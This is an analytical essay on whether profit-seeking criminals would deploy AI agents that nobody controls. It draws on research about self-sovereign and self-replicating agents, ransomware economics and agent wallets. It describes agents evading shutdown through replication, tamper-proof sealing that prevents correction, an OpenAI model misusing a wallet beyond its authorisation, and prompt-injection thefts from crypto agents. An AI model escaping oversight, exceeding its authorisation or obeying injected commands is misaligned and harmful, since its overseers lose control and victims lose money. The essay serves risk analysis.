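# Why profit-seeking criminals would rarely want AI agents nobody controls

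## What it means for an AI agent to have no owner

An ownerless AI agent is software that keeps acting in the world, perhaps earning and spending money, once nobody can direct it, stop it, or count on receiving what it earns. This is a problem for a criminal who works for money, because the less an agent depends on the person who launched it, the less that person can expect from it. An agent that pays its own bills and moves to a new server when the old one goes down can run without its launcher, and it isn't necessarily built to send that person anything.

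How much weight the puzzle can bear depends on what "no owner" means, because the phrase covers several quite different arrangements.

### Agents, open weights and wallets

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies to its user, an agent has tools that let it browse the web, run code or send a payment. It works in a loop, in which the model reads the result of the last action and picks the next one.

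A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and freely modify. This matters to a criminal because a company that hosts a model on its own computers can monitor and limit how customers use it, cut them off or withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the company has none of them over a downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent and pass the agent on, and the developer may never find out. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier in capability.

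Payment needs almost as little permission. Cryptocurrency is digital money that a payer can send without a bank, because a network of computers records who owns it on a shared ledger, the blockchain. A wallet holds the secret key that authorises spending. Whoever has that key controls the funds, without needing an account in a verified person's name (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Sovereign Agent*), and a program can hold a key as easily as a person can. Nobody can halt a transaction without controlling most of the network's computers, which is hard (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*). Stablecoins, tokens that track the value of the dollar, are a partial exception because the issuers Circle and Tether can freeze them, and do so in response to sanctions requests (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

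An agent that runs on downloaded weights and pays from its own wallet doesn't need approval from a model company or a bank, but it does need a computer, which somebody owns. Some cloud services accept cryptocurrency, so an agent refused by one provider may be able to use another, but each provider can still shut down whatever it hosts. For this reason, Allen and colleagues reject the popular claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish "intelligence autonomy", the capacity to act on perception and learning instead of fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy. It lets the agent pay without a human clicking "approve", which they call automation.

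### What "control" runs together

Suppose someone launches an agent to collect deposits on holiday flats that do not exist. The launcher chose the goal. If the launcher can log in a week later and move the agent on to another city, repair it or shut it down, the launcher also has live control. And if the deposits land somewhere the launcher can spend them, the launcher receives the proceeds. With ordinary software, the same person usually chooses the goal, has control and receives the proceeds, so the word "owner" covers all three. But a person can have one without the others. The agent might go on advertising flats for months after the launcher has lost the password, and the deposits might or might not keep arriving.

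Keeping the three apart gives four cases:

| Case | Who set the goal | Live control after launch | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agent | Launcher | Launcher has it and uses it throughout | Go to the launcher |
| Recallable autonomous agent | Launcher | Launcher has it and seldom uses it | Go to the launcher |
| Detached agent | Launcher | Nobody has it | Still set up to reach the launcher |
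| Ownerless agent | Launcher | Nobody has it | Nobody can be sure of them |

Criminals already use supervised agents. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026) describes an attack with ransomware, software that holds a victim's data for ransom. A human operator did part of the work by hand, and an AI agent did part in a loop.

The launcher of a detached agent sets up a payout channel in advance, such as a fixed cryptocurrency address, but cannot control the agent after that. The launcher can watch the money come in but can do nothing if it stops. The launcher of an ownerless agent has no control and no such channel either. Some money might still reach the launcher, who has no better claim to it than a stranger.

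If a hosting company knew an agent was running on one of its servers, it could switch off the server and end that copy. But it could not steer the agent or stop copies elsewhere, so it would not have live control and would not be the agent's owner.

An agent can also move down the table without any change to its code. A recallable agent loses its owner when the only person with the password dies, unless somebody can still receive its payouts. A detached agent becomes ownerless when its launcher loses the key to the payout address.

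### Autonomy is a different thing

An agent can work alone and still be under someone's control, although news reports tend to treat such agents as uncontrolled. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, which moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the fifth and highest level, observer. An observer can read the agent's activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but cannot give it instructions or change its course. Such an agent could run a fraud for weeks without a message from the person who launched it, and that person could still shut it down. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so a criminal with a very capable agent can choose to let it work alone and keep the switch.

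An AI agent that disobeys can still have an owner. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a June 2026 incident in which OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app. When the model failed to get the free tokens it needed for a test, it used a funded wallet without permission to pay the fees. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. The model exceeded its authorisation, but it was running inside the company that had set it the task.

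The same caution applies to JadePuffer, a ransomware case from July 2026 that the security firm Sysdig investigated. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was billed as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and executed from end to end, with no human directing it. That describes who chose the steps, but not who could have stopped the agent or who stood to collect a ransom.

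Even when an agent has no owner, there is someone to blame for what it does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power, evade shutdown and keep running after their original task ends. Nobody has authorised them to run at that point, but their actions can still be attributed to the organisation that first deployed them.

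An AI agent could come to have no owner in two ways, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes. People may deliberately deploy self-replicating agents, or an agent may begin to replicate on its own initiative. The incentives of whoever launches an agent affect deliberate release, but they have much less to do with escapes, which can happen to people who didn't intend them.

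### The self-sovereign agent

The most developed account of an agent that could operate without whoever launched it comes from Qu and colleagues (April 2026). They define a "self-sovereign agent" as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human involvement. Such an agent has four properties. Operational independence means it performs tasks without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it can acquire, manage and spend enough money or computing credit to stay running without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its strategies and tools as conditions change.

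One proposed scale has four levels leading to an AI agent with no owner. At level 1, the agent uses tools and can carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computing power. The sponsor can stop the agent by ending its process or revoking its credentials.

At level 2 the agent holds its own funds and breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C_op, where C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

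R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is the expected revenue, averaged over good and bad luck. C_op is the total operating cost over the same period. Within that total, C_inf is the cost of inference (running the model), C_tool is the cost of outside tools and other companies' models, C_cloud is rent for servers and storage, C_tx is cryptocurrency transaction fees, and C_retry is money wasted on failed attempts.

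Qu and colleagues cite a recent model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week without a break. They also cite another developer's agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The cost and the earnings are close, but they come from different systems, so they do not show that any agent has broken even.

In April, revenue looked like the weak side. Qu and colleagues pointed to the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. Leading agents had succeeded about 2.5% of the time. That figure is from 2025 and is a poor guide to later agents. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. An agent that needs no company's permission gets such improvements later, because it has to run on open-weight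 models, which trail the frontier by some months.

The break-even condition doesn't include any payment to whoever launched the agent, so an agent could meet it for years and pay its launcher nothing. Qu and colleagues outline wallet arrangements that would give the launcher a share of the earnings, but the agent doesn't need them to survive.

A level 2 agent still runs on a particular host or through a particular account, and whoever shuts that down stops the agent however much money it has. Level 3 removes the weakness through copying. The agent rents new machines, transfers its keys and memory to them and treats each machine as disposable. It persists when

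λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

that is, when new working copies start at a faster rate than defenders shut old ones down. If five copies start each day and defenders remove four, the population grows. If the numbers are the other way round it dwindles to nothing. While only a few copies exist, a run of bad luck could finish them off even at a favourable rate, so the inequality describes a tendency and guarantees nothing.

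Researchers disagree about how near this is. Allen and colleagues, in a survey they revised in August 2026, still judged replication onto outside machines to be out of reach. The tests behind that judgement found that models struggled particularly with identity verification. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, reports models that copied themselves onto machines they had hacked, which requires no identity verification. The paper also gives the plainest description of the result, a spreading population with no single off-switch and no owner.

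At level 4 the agent can also revise its own methods. It proposes a change, tests it, puts it into use and reverses it if results get worse. Qu and colleagues call the outcome "launch-and-detach" because the agent no longer needs its developer's direction to operate. They analyze only agents that keep the broad objective the developer gave them, such as survival or steady revenue, even after the developer no longer controls them.

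A self-sovereign agent may be either detached or ownerless, depending on whether it has a payout channel. An agent can also be ownerless but far from self-sovereign. For example, someone could pay a month's rent on a server, start an agent with no payout channel and throw away the password. That agent would be ownerless, but it would probably last only until the rent ran out.

### From victim to spendable money

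A criminal seeking profit online first has to reach victims, by deceiving them or breaking into their computers. The criminal then has to collect a payment, from the victims or from a buyer of stolen data. The last step is the cash-out, which turns the proceeds into money the criminal can spend without the police tracing or seizing it.

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, making them unreadable without a key, and the attackers demand money for the key. Many attackers also copy the data and threaten to publish it. In agentic ransomware, an AI agent carries out most of these steps instead of a person.

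Criminals usually keep live control over malware through a command channel, a connection that carries instructions to infected machines and data back. A worm depends on this channel less than most malware does because it copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. A worm's author may or may not keep a command channel.

A smart contract, by contrast, is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them when coded conditions are met. Marino and Juels stress that, in most cases, even its creator cannot alter it once it is in place. Payment can therefore go ahead without anyone there to approve it or able to correct a mistake.

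Authorities have the most leverage when someone converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Blockchain addresses carry no names, but the ledger of payments between them is generally public, and Marino and Juels identify the exchanges and other places that handle this conversion as the points where control is still possible. Regulators require many of these businesses to check who their customers are. An ownerless agent may never need to use one, because it can spend cryptocurrency directly on servers and model access, but a person who launches an agent and wants to pay rent with the proceeds will probably have to.

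## The case that a criminal needs control to get paid

Any of the steps between a victim and spendable money can fail in ways that nobody foresaw when the agent was launched. According to the view that criminal profit needs control, the criminal's income depends on being able to step in when a step fails.

A criminal who launches an AI agent without keeping live control of it risks not getting paid, whether or not the agent is capable. If the agent can't handle failures alone, it will eventually break down, and nobody will be able to repair it. A more capable agent could handle many failures itself, but it can also decide where the money goes, and the criminal has no remedy if it sends the money elsewhere.

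### Choosing victims and agreeing a price

How criminals earn is clearest in ransomware, because victims bargain with the attackers in writing and many of the chats have become public. Until about 2016, most ransomware attackers set a fixed price and didn't negotiate. Few victims paid, largely because they distrusted the attackers or didn't know how to use cryptocurrency. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) studies the bargaining that replaced fixed prices. It draws on records of 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, taken from police files and a firm that helps victims respond, and on 237 transcripts of negotiations with 23 gangs.

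In the attack records, low fixed demands with no bargaining rarely brought payment, especially below €10,000. Victims paid more often when the gang started with a high demand and then offered a discount. This is partly because gangs bargain with richer victims and because victims who were never going to pay drop out early. Similarly, in the transcripts, none of the 43 victims whose chats had ten or fewer messages paid, compared with 20% of those with 26 to 50 messages and about 45% of those with more than 50. Part of this difference is probably due to victims who had already decided to pay and so had a reason to keep writing.

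Gangs kept to fixed prices where bargaining would have taken more time than the ransom was worth. An AI agent would make bargaining much less work, and it could bargain whether or not anyone controlled it. It could also choose victims without being controlled. Gangs work out what a victim can afford before they activate the ransomware, according to NCC Group's *We wait because we know you*, and an agent could read the same financial accounts. So the transcripts show that a person or an agent has to answer the victim, but they don't show that a criminal has to control the agent to get paid.

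Control matters more when a pricing policy turns out to be bad. The gang LockBit 3.0 offered an average discount of 7.7% in its chats, and only 6.7% of its victims paid. Three more flexible gangs, Akira, Conti and REvil, were each paid by 31% to 35% of theirs. The discount may not explain the gap, because its size no longer predicted payment once Meurs and colleagues accounted for the number of messages. Still, a gang that sees such results can change its approach, while someone who has launched an agent they can't control has to rely on the agent to do so.

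Policies that once worked also become less effective over time. The gang CL0P buys an exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used business software, steals data from as many of the software's users as it can, and then extorts each one. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021, when stealing data without encrypting it was still a fairly new tactic. By the fifth campaign, in late 2025, the approach had become much less effective. An agent launched in 2021 with CL0P's original instructions would have needed either a controller to update them or the judgement to update them itself.

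Payment rates have also fallen across the market as a whole. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites an estimate that about 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low, and one firm's figure of under 21% for its own cases in the third quarter of 2026. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in that quarter. When about four in five victims refuse to pay, a criminal's income depends heavily on the few who can be persuaded.

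Even so, control does not guarantee income. LockBit rented its software to affiliates, crews that carried out the break-ins. According to research by Max Smeets that WeLiveSecurity describes, the gang had 194 affiliates at its height, between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 110 got as far as a negotiation and 80 received money, so more than half earned nothing despite having live control of their attacks.

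### Why a victim would trust an extortionist

A ransomware victim pays first and relies on the gang's promise to hand over the decryption key afterwards. No court will help if the gang breaks that promise. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models the victim's trust in the attacker (τ) separately from the credibility of the threat (κ). A gang that makes credible threats can still earn little if victims don't believe that paying will help.

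As an invented example, suppose a company would pay up to €100,000 to be certain of getting its files back. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the gang will restore them, the offer is worth at most €90,000. If it thinks the chance is 20%, the offer is worth at most €20,000, and the company may do better to rebuild its systems.

Gangs therefore work to look reliable. Hoevel examined the dark-web sites of ten prominent ransomware groups and found six kinds of feature that build trust, including tools that decrypt a sample file, channels for talking to the gang, and published "ethical" policies. The Onyx group's software, however, effectively destroyed any file larger than two megabytes, so payment could not bring those files back. In SC Media's *What to make of Onyx*, a professional negotiator could not explain this, since it gave victims a reason not to deal with the group. Negotiators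 try to screen out gangs with a record of bad faith, and a gang's reputation affects how much it can collect.

Most gangs deliver a key once they are paid. Only 3 of the 119 paying victims in the records that Meurs and colleagues studied never received one. Cases where delivery went wrong and somebody fixed it are more telling. In 2020 a manufacturer bargained a demand of about €38,000 down to about €22,000 in a day, paid, and received only one of the three keys it needed. It persuaded the gang to release the other two at no extra charge by pointing out how much a broken promise would hurt the gang's reputation.

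That argument worked because the gang expected to have future victims and had someone who could find the missing keys. An agent without a controller might meet both conditions, since it could hold the keys itself and build a track record by keeping one name across many attacks. But a new agent starts with no track record, and its launcher can't vouch for it or fix a fault in its decryption software. If one agent behaved as Onyx did, victims could also become less willing to pay other agents they couldn't tell apart from it.

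Control does much less to make extortionists' other promise, to delete stolen data, believable, because even a well-run gang can't prove that no other copy exists. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns victims against paying for that promise at all. The argument from trust is strongest where the victim can check the result, such as whether a decryption key opens the files.

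### Accounts that close

After victims have paid, the criminal still has to get the money out. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), written by two people who work on fraud at the ride-hailing company Grab, argues that this step is the hardest part of organised fraud to expand. A fraudster can create thousands of fake customers with scripts, and each one costs less than the last. The accounts that receive the money don't get cheaper. Each needs a bank card, a registered merchant or a money mule (a person who lends an account to criminals), and each of these has to pass its own identity check or be recruited separately.

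He and Loh call the result the fraudster's trilemma. An organised group can have any two of large scale, low cost and a cash-out spread over many accounts, but not all three. Groups that want profit keep the first two and run their money through a few accounts, which makes them easier to catch, as He and Loh found when they went back over two real frauds. In one, which involved abuse of discount offers, only 16% of the customer accounts with a warning sign were fraudulent. When they looked instead for merchants where the sign was concentrated, more than 91% of the accounts they flagged were fraudulent, and they caught over 99% of the known fraudsters.

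Two cases from one company can't establish a general rule, but earlier research on a different crime found the same weak point. He and Loh cite a study of spam advertising in which a few banks processed the vast majority of purchases. Spammers could replace their web addresses and servers far more easily than they could replace those banks.

Payout accounts are therefore scarce for a launcher, and they don't last. When a platform discovers a fraud, it freezes the money, so somebody has to move funds out before then and find a new account when one closes. A detached agent that pays into a single account stops earning for its launcher when that account closes, even if it goes on deceiving victims for months. Cryptocurrency weakens the argument, because an address needs no identity check. He and Loh accept that their trilemma constrains criminals less where they can convert cryptocurrency through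 businesses with lax controls.

### What criminals discuss on their forums

If cashing out and customer service limit what criminals earn, criminals should want AI that helps with both. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for signs of this in CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of cybercrime forums and chat channels. They picked out 97,895 discussions that touched on AI between November 2022 and December 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and read about 3,200 closely. A later sample extended the study to 10 July 2026.

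Hughes and colleagues treat cybercrime as a world of small start-ups. These have to find a business model, reach customers and grow, but without outside investors and with the police trying to close them down. Technical skill matters less than outsiders suppose, because ready-made tools are easy to find. The "boring" work of administration, cashing out and managing customers holds many of these businesses back.

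AI had spread mainly to schemes that already ran at large scale and made little profit per victim or click. Forum members used it to fill websites with text that would attract advertising money, to run social media bots, and to write messages for romance scams. Some used it to make e-books, a business that often brings in only a few hundred dollars a week. Even these schemes took considerable human work. People edited the text, watched for changes in the platforms' rules, and introduced automated content slowly so that the platforms would not ban them.

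Until the end of 2025, forum members hardly discussed using agents for the logistics of crime. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that would handle cash-out or maintain networks of infected computers. In 2026 many forum members began using AI coding tools, and some discussed agents, mostly for routine maintenance and running bots. In an earlier discussion of AI-written websites, one member would not let an AI work on code unsupervised, because it might make mistakes and would use up a paid allowance within a day. The same worry would apply at least as much to an agent handling stolen money.

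Hughes and colleagues also imagine a more radical future, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex. In it, criminals sell one another a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a package of agents that earns its buyer passive income. Hughes and colleagues think even this package would need some human labour, because the tools would be unreliable and the police and rival criminals would keep adapting.

The study does not discuss ownerless agents, so applying it to them is an inference. People who run a business for income, and who struggle most with collecting that income, would value an agent that collected it for them but have no use for one that collected it for itself. The same reasoning applies to a gang-in-a-box, since nobody would buy one for passive income unless the income came to the buyer.

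The evidence has gaps because it comes from forums that anyone can join, while the most professional gangs talk in private. It also ends in July 2026, the month of the JadePuffer attack. The lack of forum discussion about agents without owners is a reasonable sign that small-time criminals weren't looking for them, but we can infer little from it about a skilled group working alone.

### Stopping in time

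A crime that spreads too far can become impossible to profit from. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives the example of Conficker, a worm from 2008. It infected so many machines, and drew so much attention from security researchers, that the Ukrainian criminals who had launched it to make money considered it "too hot to use".

Halstead and Righetti know of no case in which criminals working for themselves, rather than for a state, designed a worm to infect and damage as many systems as possible. They suggest the likely reasons include the cost of bargaining with huge numbers of victims and the danger of provoking governments. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after their attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident. Another gang, BlackMatter, avoids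 certain sectors so as not to provoke governments.

A criminal who still controls an agent after launching it can tell it to leave hospitals alone once an attack on one makes the news. Without that control, the criminal has to think of every such limit beforehand. Control doesn't always prevent mistakes, since people ran the DarkSide attack and still misjudged the reaction. A recall order wouldn't have undone the damage, but it can prevent the next attack.

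### The launcher's profit

These functions of control fit into a simple model of what a launcher can expect to gain:

gain = share received × takings − costs − chance of capture × loss if caught

Takings are what victims pay, and the share received is the fraction of takings the launcher can eventually spend. Costs include computing power and paid helpers. The loss if caught is the monetary value placed on prison and confiscated property. The following figures are invented and show only how these parts work together.

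| Agent | Share received × takings | Costs | Chance of capture × loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.7 × 100,000 = 70,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 × 400,000 = 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Detached | 0.5 × 40,000 = 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.03 × 400,000 = 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Ownerless | 0 × 40,000 = 0 | 2,000 | 0.03 × 400,000 = 12,000 | −14,000 |

The controlled agent takes in more because its launcher can change a bad pricing policy and keep promises to victims. More of that money reaches the launcher, who can replace closed accounts. The detached agent is cheaper to run and, in this example, less likely to lead the police to its launcher, but it still earns much less. Even if detachment removed the risk of capture, the gain would rise only to 18,000, less than half the controlled agent's gain.

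Assuming that the launcher receives none of an ownerless agent's takings is a simplification, since some money might arrive by luck. But to break even, the launcher would have to receive 35% of the takings without any arrangement to send them.

Other inputs can reverse the order of the first two rows. If the chance of capture with a controlled agent were 13.5% instead of 5%, the controlled agent would earn no more than the detached one. The table also counts only one launch. If one person could release seven detached agents in the time it takes to run one controlled agent, and each earned as much as the one in the table, together they would bring in 42,000, slightly more than the controlled agent. A criminal short of time might then prefer to let agents run unattended, but that alone isn't a reason to give up the power to recall them.

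### A key that can stay in the drawer

Autonomous agents appeal to criminals largely because they save work. Hilt and McArdle, of the security company Trend Micro, forecast agents that will manage crimes from the search for victims to the final payment with little human oversight. In the long term, they expect criminal enterprises that can operate independently of their creators, while criminal leaders become designers and teachers of AI systems. The forecast comes from a company that sells defences, but even if it comes true, a criminal who launches an agent can save all that labour and still keep the password needed to recall it.

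A recall key is an option in the financial sense, a right to do something without an obligation to do it. A criminal who launches an agent and never needs the key can leave it unused. If the payout account closes or the agent starts attacking hospitals, the key may save the income or prevent an arrest. So apart from any harm that comes from holding it, the key can't leave the criminal worse off.

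Suppose something goes wrong in one launch out of four, and stepping in would save the launcher 8,000 each time. The key is then worth 2,000 per launch on average, so throwing it away makes sense only if keeping it does more harm than that.

That condition is easy to meet in some circumstances. If getting caught would mean a loss of 400,000, a key does more harm than good when it raises the chance of capture by more than half a percentage point. A working password on a launcher's laptop is evidence. Control can also weaken a threat, because a victim who knows someone can call off the attack may try to bargain or wait.

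Keeping control also means maintaining a command channel, which takes money and attention, but a launcher who finds it too expensive can let it lapse later rather than give it up at launch. Customers' distrust may be a harder problem. People who put money into a shared criminal fund could fear that whoever holds the key will empty it, and might trust only a smart contract that nobody can alter. The launcher could then earn more by giving up the key, provided the contract still paid the launcher a share.

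## The case that money can come back without control

A launcher who gives up the key to a shared fund but keeps a share of it can receive money from an agent without steering it. The case for control treats the two as inseparable, but outside crime people often have one without the other. Songwriters, for example, collect royalties without choosing what radio stations play. They can sue if the royalties stop, whereas a criminal needs something other than a court to keep the money coming.

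### Three ways to divide the money

Qu and colleagues cover payment in their discussion of how self-sovereign agents copy themselves, because the developer has to decide in advance who gets the money the copies earn.

In one arrangement, each copy has an independent wallet. It holds its own keys and keeps all its revenue, so the developer gets neither control nor income. These copies are ownerless in the sense used here.

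With a shared wallet, every copy pays into and draws on one wallet that the developer set up. The developer benefits directly from what the copies earn, and can slow or stop them by withdrawing the money they need, so the developer still has a crude kind of live control.

In the last arrangement, each copy pays the developer a tax. The copy has a private wallet for its own running costs and a second wallet it shares with the developer. When the private balance passes a threshold, the copy moves a fraction of the surplus into the shared wallet. If the threshold is 500 and the rate is 30%, a copy holding 680 has a surplus of 180 and transfers 54. The copy is a detached agent because the developer can spend the 54 but can't touch the money in the private wallet.

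Qu and colleagues expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear early because both earn the developer money. Independent wallets give the best protection against outside interference, but their developers earn nothing from them. This prediction is based on incentives, not a count of real agents. Still, even these researchers, who think self-sovereign agents are close, expect the early ones to pay their developers.

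### Independence from whom?

Qu and colleagues also record an objection to their forecast, that developers have too little incentive to build fully self-sovereign agents because an agent that is harder to control may stop making money for its developer. They reply that many of the risks to a deployed agent come from platforms, which suspend accounts, limit how much a program can use a service, and change their policies. An agent that depends on no single platform loses less when one shuts it out, so it should last longer and earn more.

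Account closures are a good reason to make an agent independent of any one hosting company, but they don't give the developer who launches it a reason to give up control, which was the point of the objection. The agent can spread itself over five hosting companies while the developer keeps a password that works on all five.

To support launching a detached agent, the argument also needs the premise that the launcher's link to the agent is a weak point. This could be true if investigators could follow the link to the agent and shut it down. A detached agent might then outlive a controlled one and pay its launcher for longer. But the argument doesn't extend to ownerless agents, because it depends on better long-term returns, and an agent with an independent wallet returns nothing to the person deciding whether to build it.

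Qu and colleagues also suggest that some developers may release agents with independent wallets as open-ended experiments, much as others launched Bitcoin and the World Wide Web without seeking profit. Ownerless agents may well appear this way, but this gives a profit-seeking criminal no reason to make one.

### What a 30% share is worth

We can extend the tax example to compare a detached agent with a controlled one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes a surplus of 180 every day and pays its launcher 54. Each day there is a 5% chance that somebody shuts it down, so it lasts 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 days on average. If there is a further 5% chance each day that the agent keeps running but stops paying, the payments have a 10% chance of ending each day and last 10 days on average.

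| Arrangement | Launcher's income per day | Average days of payment | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner takes the whole surplus | 180 | 20 | 3,600 |
| Detached agent that pays reliably | 54 | 20 | 1,080 |
| Detached agent that may stop paying | 54 | 10 | 540 |

It would take seven of the unreliable agents, or four reliable ones, to out-earn one controlled agent. The seven would bring in 3,780, only 180 more than the controlled agent's owner gets, so the six extra launches would have to cost less than 30 each to leave a gain.

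Longer survival can make up for the loss of control only if the agent is reliable. A reliable agent would match the owner's income if it lasted 67 days, which means cutting the daily chance of shutdown from 5% to 1.5%. An unreliable agent would fall short even if nobody could ever shut it down, because its payments would still end after 20 days on average and total 1,080. A launcher who gives up control therefore has more to gain from an agent that keeps paying than from one that is hard to shut down.

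In the table, the controlled agent is also assumed to last 20 days. If control exposes it to shutdown, as in the extra premise, the gap narrows. But the controlled agent's average life would have to fall to 6 days before the reliable detached agent did as well, and to 3 days before the unreliable one did.

The detached agent can also spend the 126 a day it keeps on copies, which cost 630 each, so it could start a new one every five days. If the copies pay the tax too, the number of paying agents grows by about 10% a day, even with the same risks of shutdown and lapsed payment. The launcher would then have received 3,600 after about three weeks. However, an owner who keeps the recall key could let agents reinvest the same 126. Copying is therefore a reason to give up control only when there are too many copies to manage, or when managing them is what gets the launcher caught.

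### Why the payments might stop

The 5% chance of lost payments is made up, but there are several ways to lose them.

The agent might change its goal, and Qu and colleagues leave agents that rewrite their own goals as an open problem. Even a fixed goal protects the tax only if the tax is part of it. An agent whose goal is to survive may test changes to its methods and find that it does better without paying the tax, whereas an agent whose goal is to send money to the launcher would reject that change. The launcher cannot correct a carelessly worded goal later. Even careful wording may not protect the tax for long, since Qu and colleagues say that attempts at self-improvement can damage behaviour that used to work.

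Other people might take the agent over. Marino and Juels describe how AIxbt, an agent with its own cryptocurrency, sent $100,000 worth to an attacker who had inserted a command into its input. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), a study based on thirteen interviews with people who work on agents that hold their own keys, reports a less direct method. One interviewee described Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents breed and compete. Adversaries flooded an agent's social media feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. A rival gang that could do this to a criminal's agent might redirect the tax to itself and leave everything else running. The launcher would see the income stop and could not do anything about it.

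Simple mistakes can cost as much as an attack. Marino and Juels also mention Lobstar Wilde, an agent that mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Nobody can reverse a transfer like that on a blockchain.

Copying makes small faults worse. Suppose one copy loses its payment instruction. It now keeps all 180 a day and can afford a new copy every three and a half days instead of every five. Its copies inherit the fault. With the figures above, the non-payers increase by about 24% a day and the payers by 10%, so before long most of the population pays nothing, although no agent set out to cheat. The launcher's income may keep rising until the non-payers start to compete with the payers for customers or victims.

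The launcher also can't easily tell why deposits have stopped. The public ledger doesn't show whether the agent has gone offline, is short of money, or is withholding it. The agent may also owe nothing, because it spends so freely on extra computing power that it never reaches the threshold of 500. An owner could read the agent's logs and correct it. The launcher of a detached agent might be able to read the logs too, if some connection remains, but couldn't act on them.

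### Payments the agent can't refuse

All these problems are less serious when fixed code, rather than the agent, makes the payment. A smart contract could divide every incoming sum before the agent could touch it, sending 30% to the launcher and 70% to the agent. Even if the agent's goals changed or its memory became corrupted, it could not change the split.

However, the contract can only split the money that reaches it. If the agent chooses which address to give its customers, it can give them a different one, by mistake or because somebody has tampered with the agent. Although the fixed code guarantees the launcher's percentage, the agent still determines how much money that percentage applies to.

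Builders can fix more than the wallet in place. Hu and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer chip that run a program so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The chip can also prove which code is running. Nous Research, an AI developer, helped put an agent and the passwords to its email and Twitter accounts in one of these environments, so the human developers never had access to them. A launcher can therefore give up control in a way outsiders can check.

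Sealing an agent off doesn't make its decisions reliable, though. According to Hu and colleagues, the central dilemma of such systems is that the hardware that stops people from interfering with the agent also stops them from correcting it. One of their interviewees said it is very difficult to have an off-switch inside the sealed area unless someone builds it in from the start. A launcher who wants income can rely on fixed code to divide the money, but it is a poor substitute for control over the business. A tax the agent can choose to stop paying is worth less than either fixed code or control, and an agent with such a tax is close to ownerless.

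Hu and colleagues found that builders accept this mainly to gain trust, which supports the earlier point about customers who fear whoever holds the key. One interviewee said people trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off its funds.

### Profit from an agent's fame

A launcher can profit from an agent that never sends them anything by holding a token, a tradable digital asset, whose price depends on how much attention the agent gets. If the agent becomes famous, other people buy the token, its price rises, and the launcher sells. The agent doesn't need to be loyal or have a way to send the launcher money.

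The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey set up to post on Twitter. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that Andreessen, an investor, sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October 2024 the bot endorsed GOAT, a memecoin (a token with no use beyond its popularity) that other people had created. According to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, the value of all GOAT tokens rose to nearly $300 million within about a week, and the bot's own wallet passed $500,000. Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, which he said were gifts he had not traded.

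Truth Terminal was never ownerless, although Hu and colleagues describe it as a bot that managed its own wallet. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes Ayrey, the bot's creator, saying that he managed the wallet, and adds that the bot could only produce text and could not trade. So the case shows that an agent's fame can enrich people who hold a token, including the agent's creator, but not that this still works once the creator has given up control.

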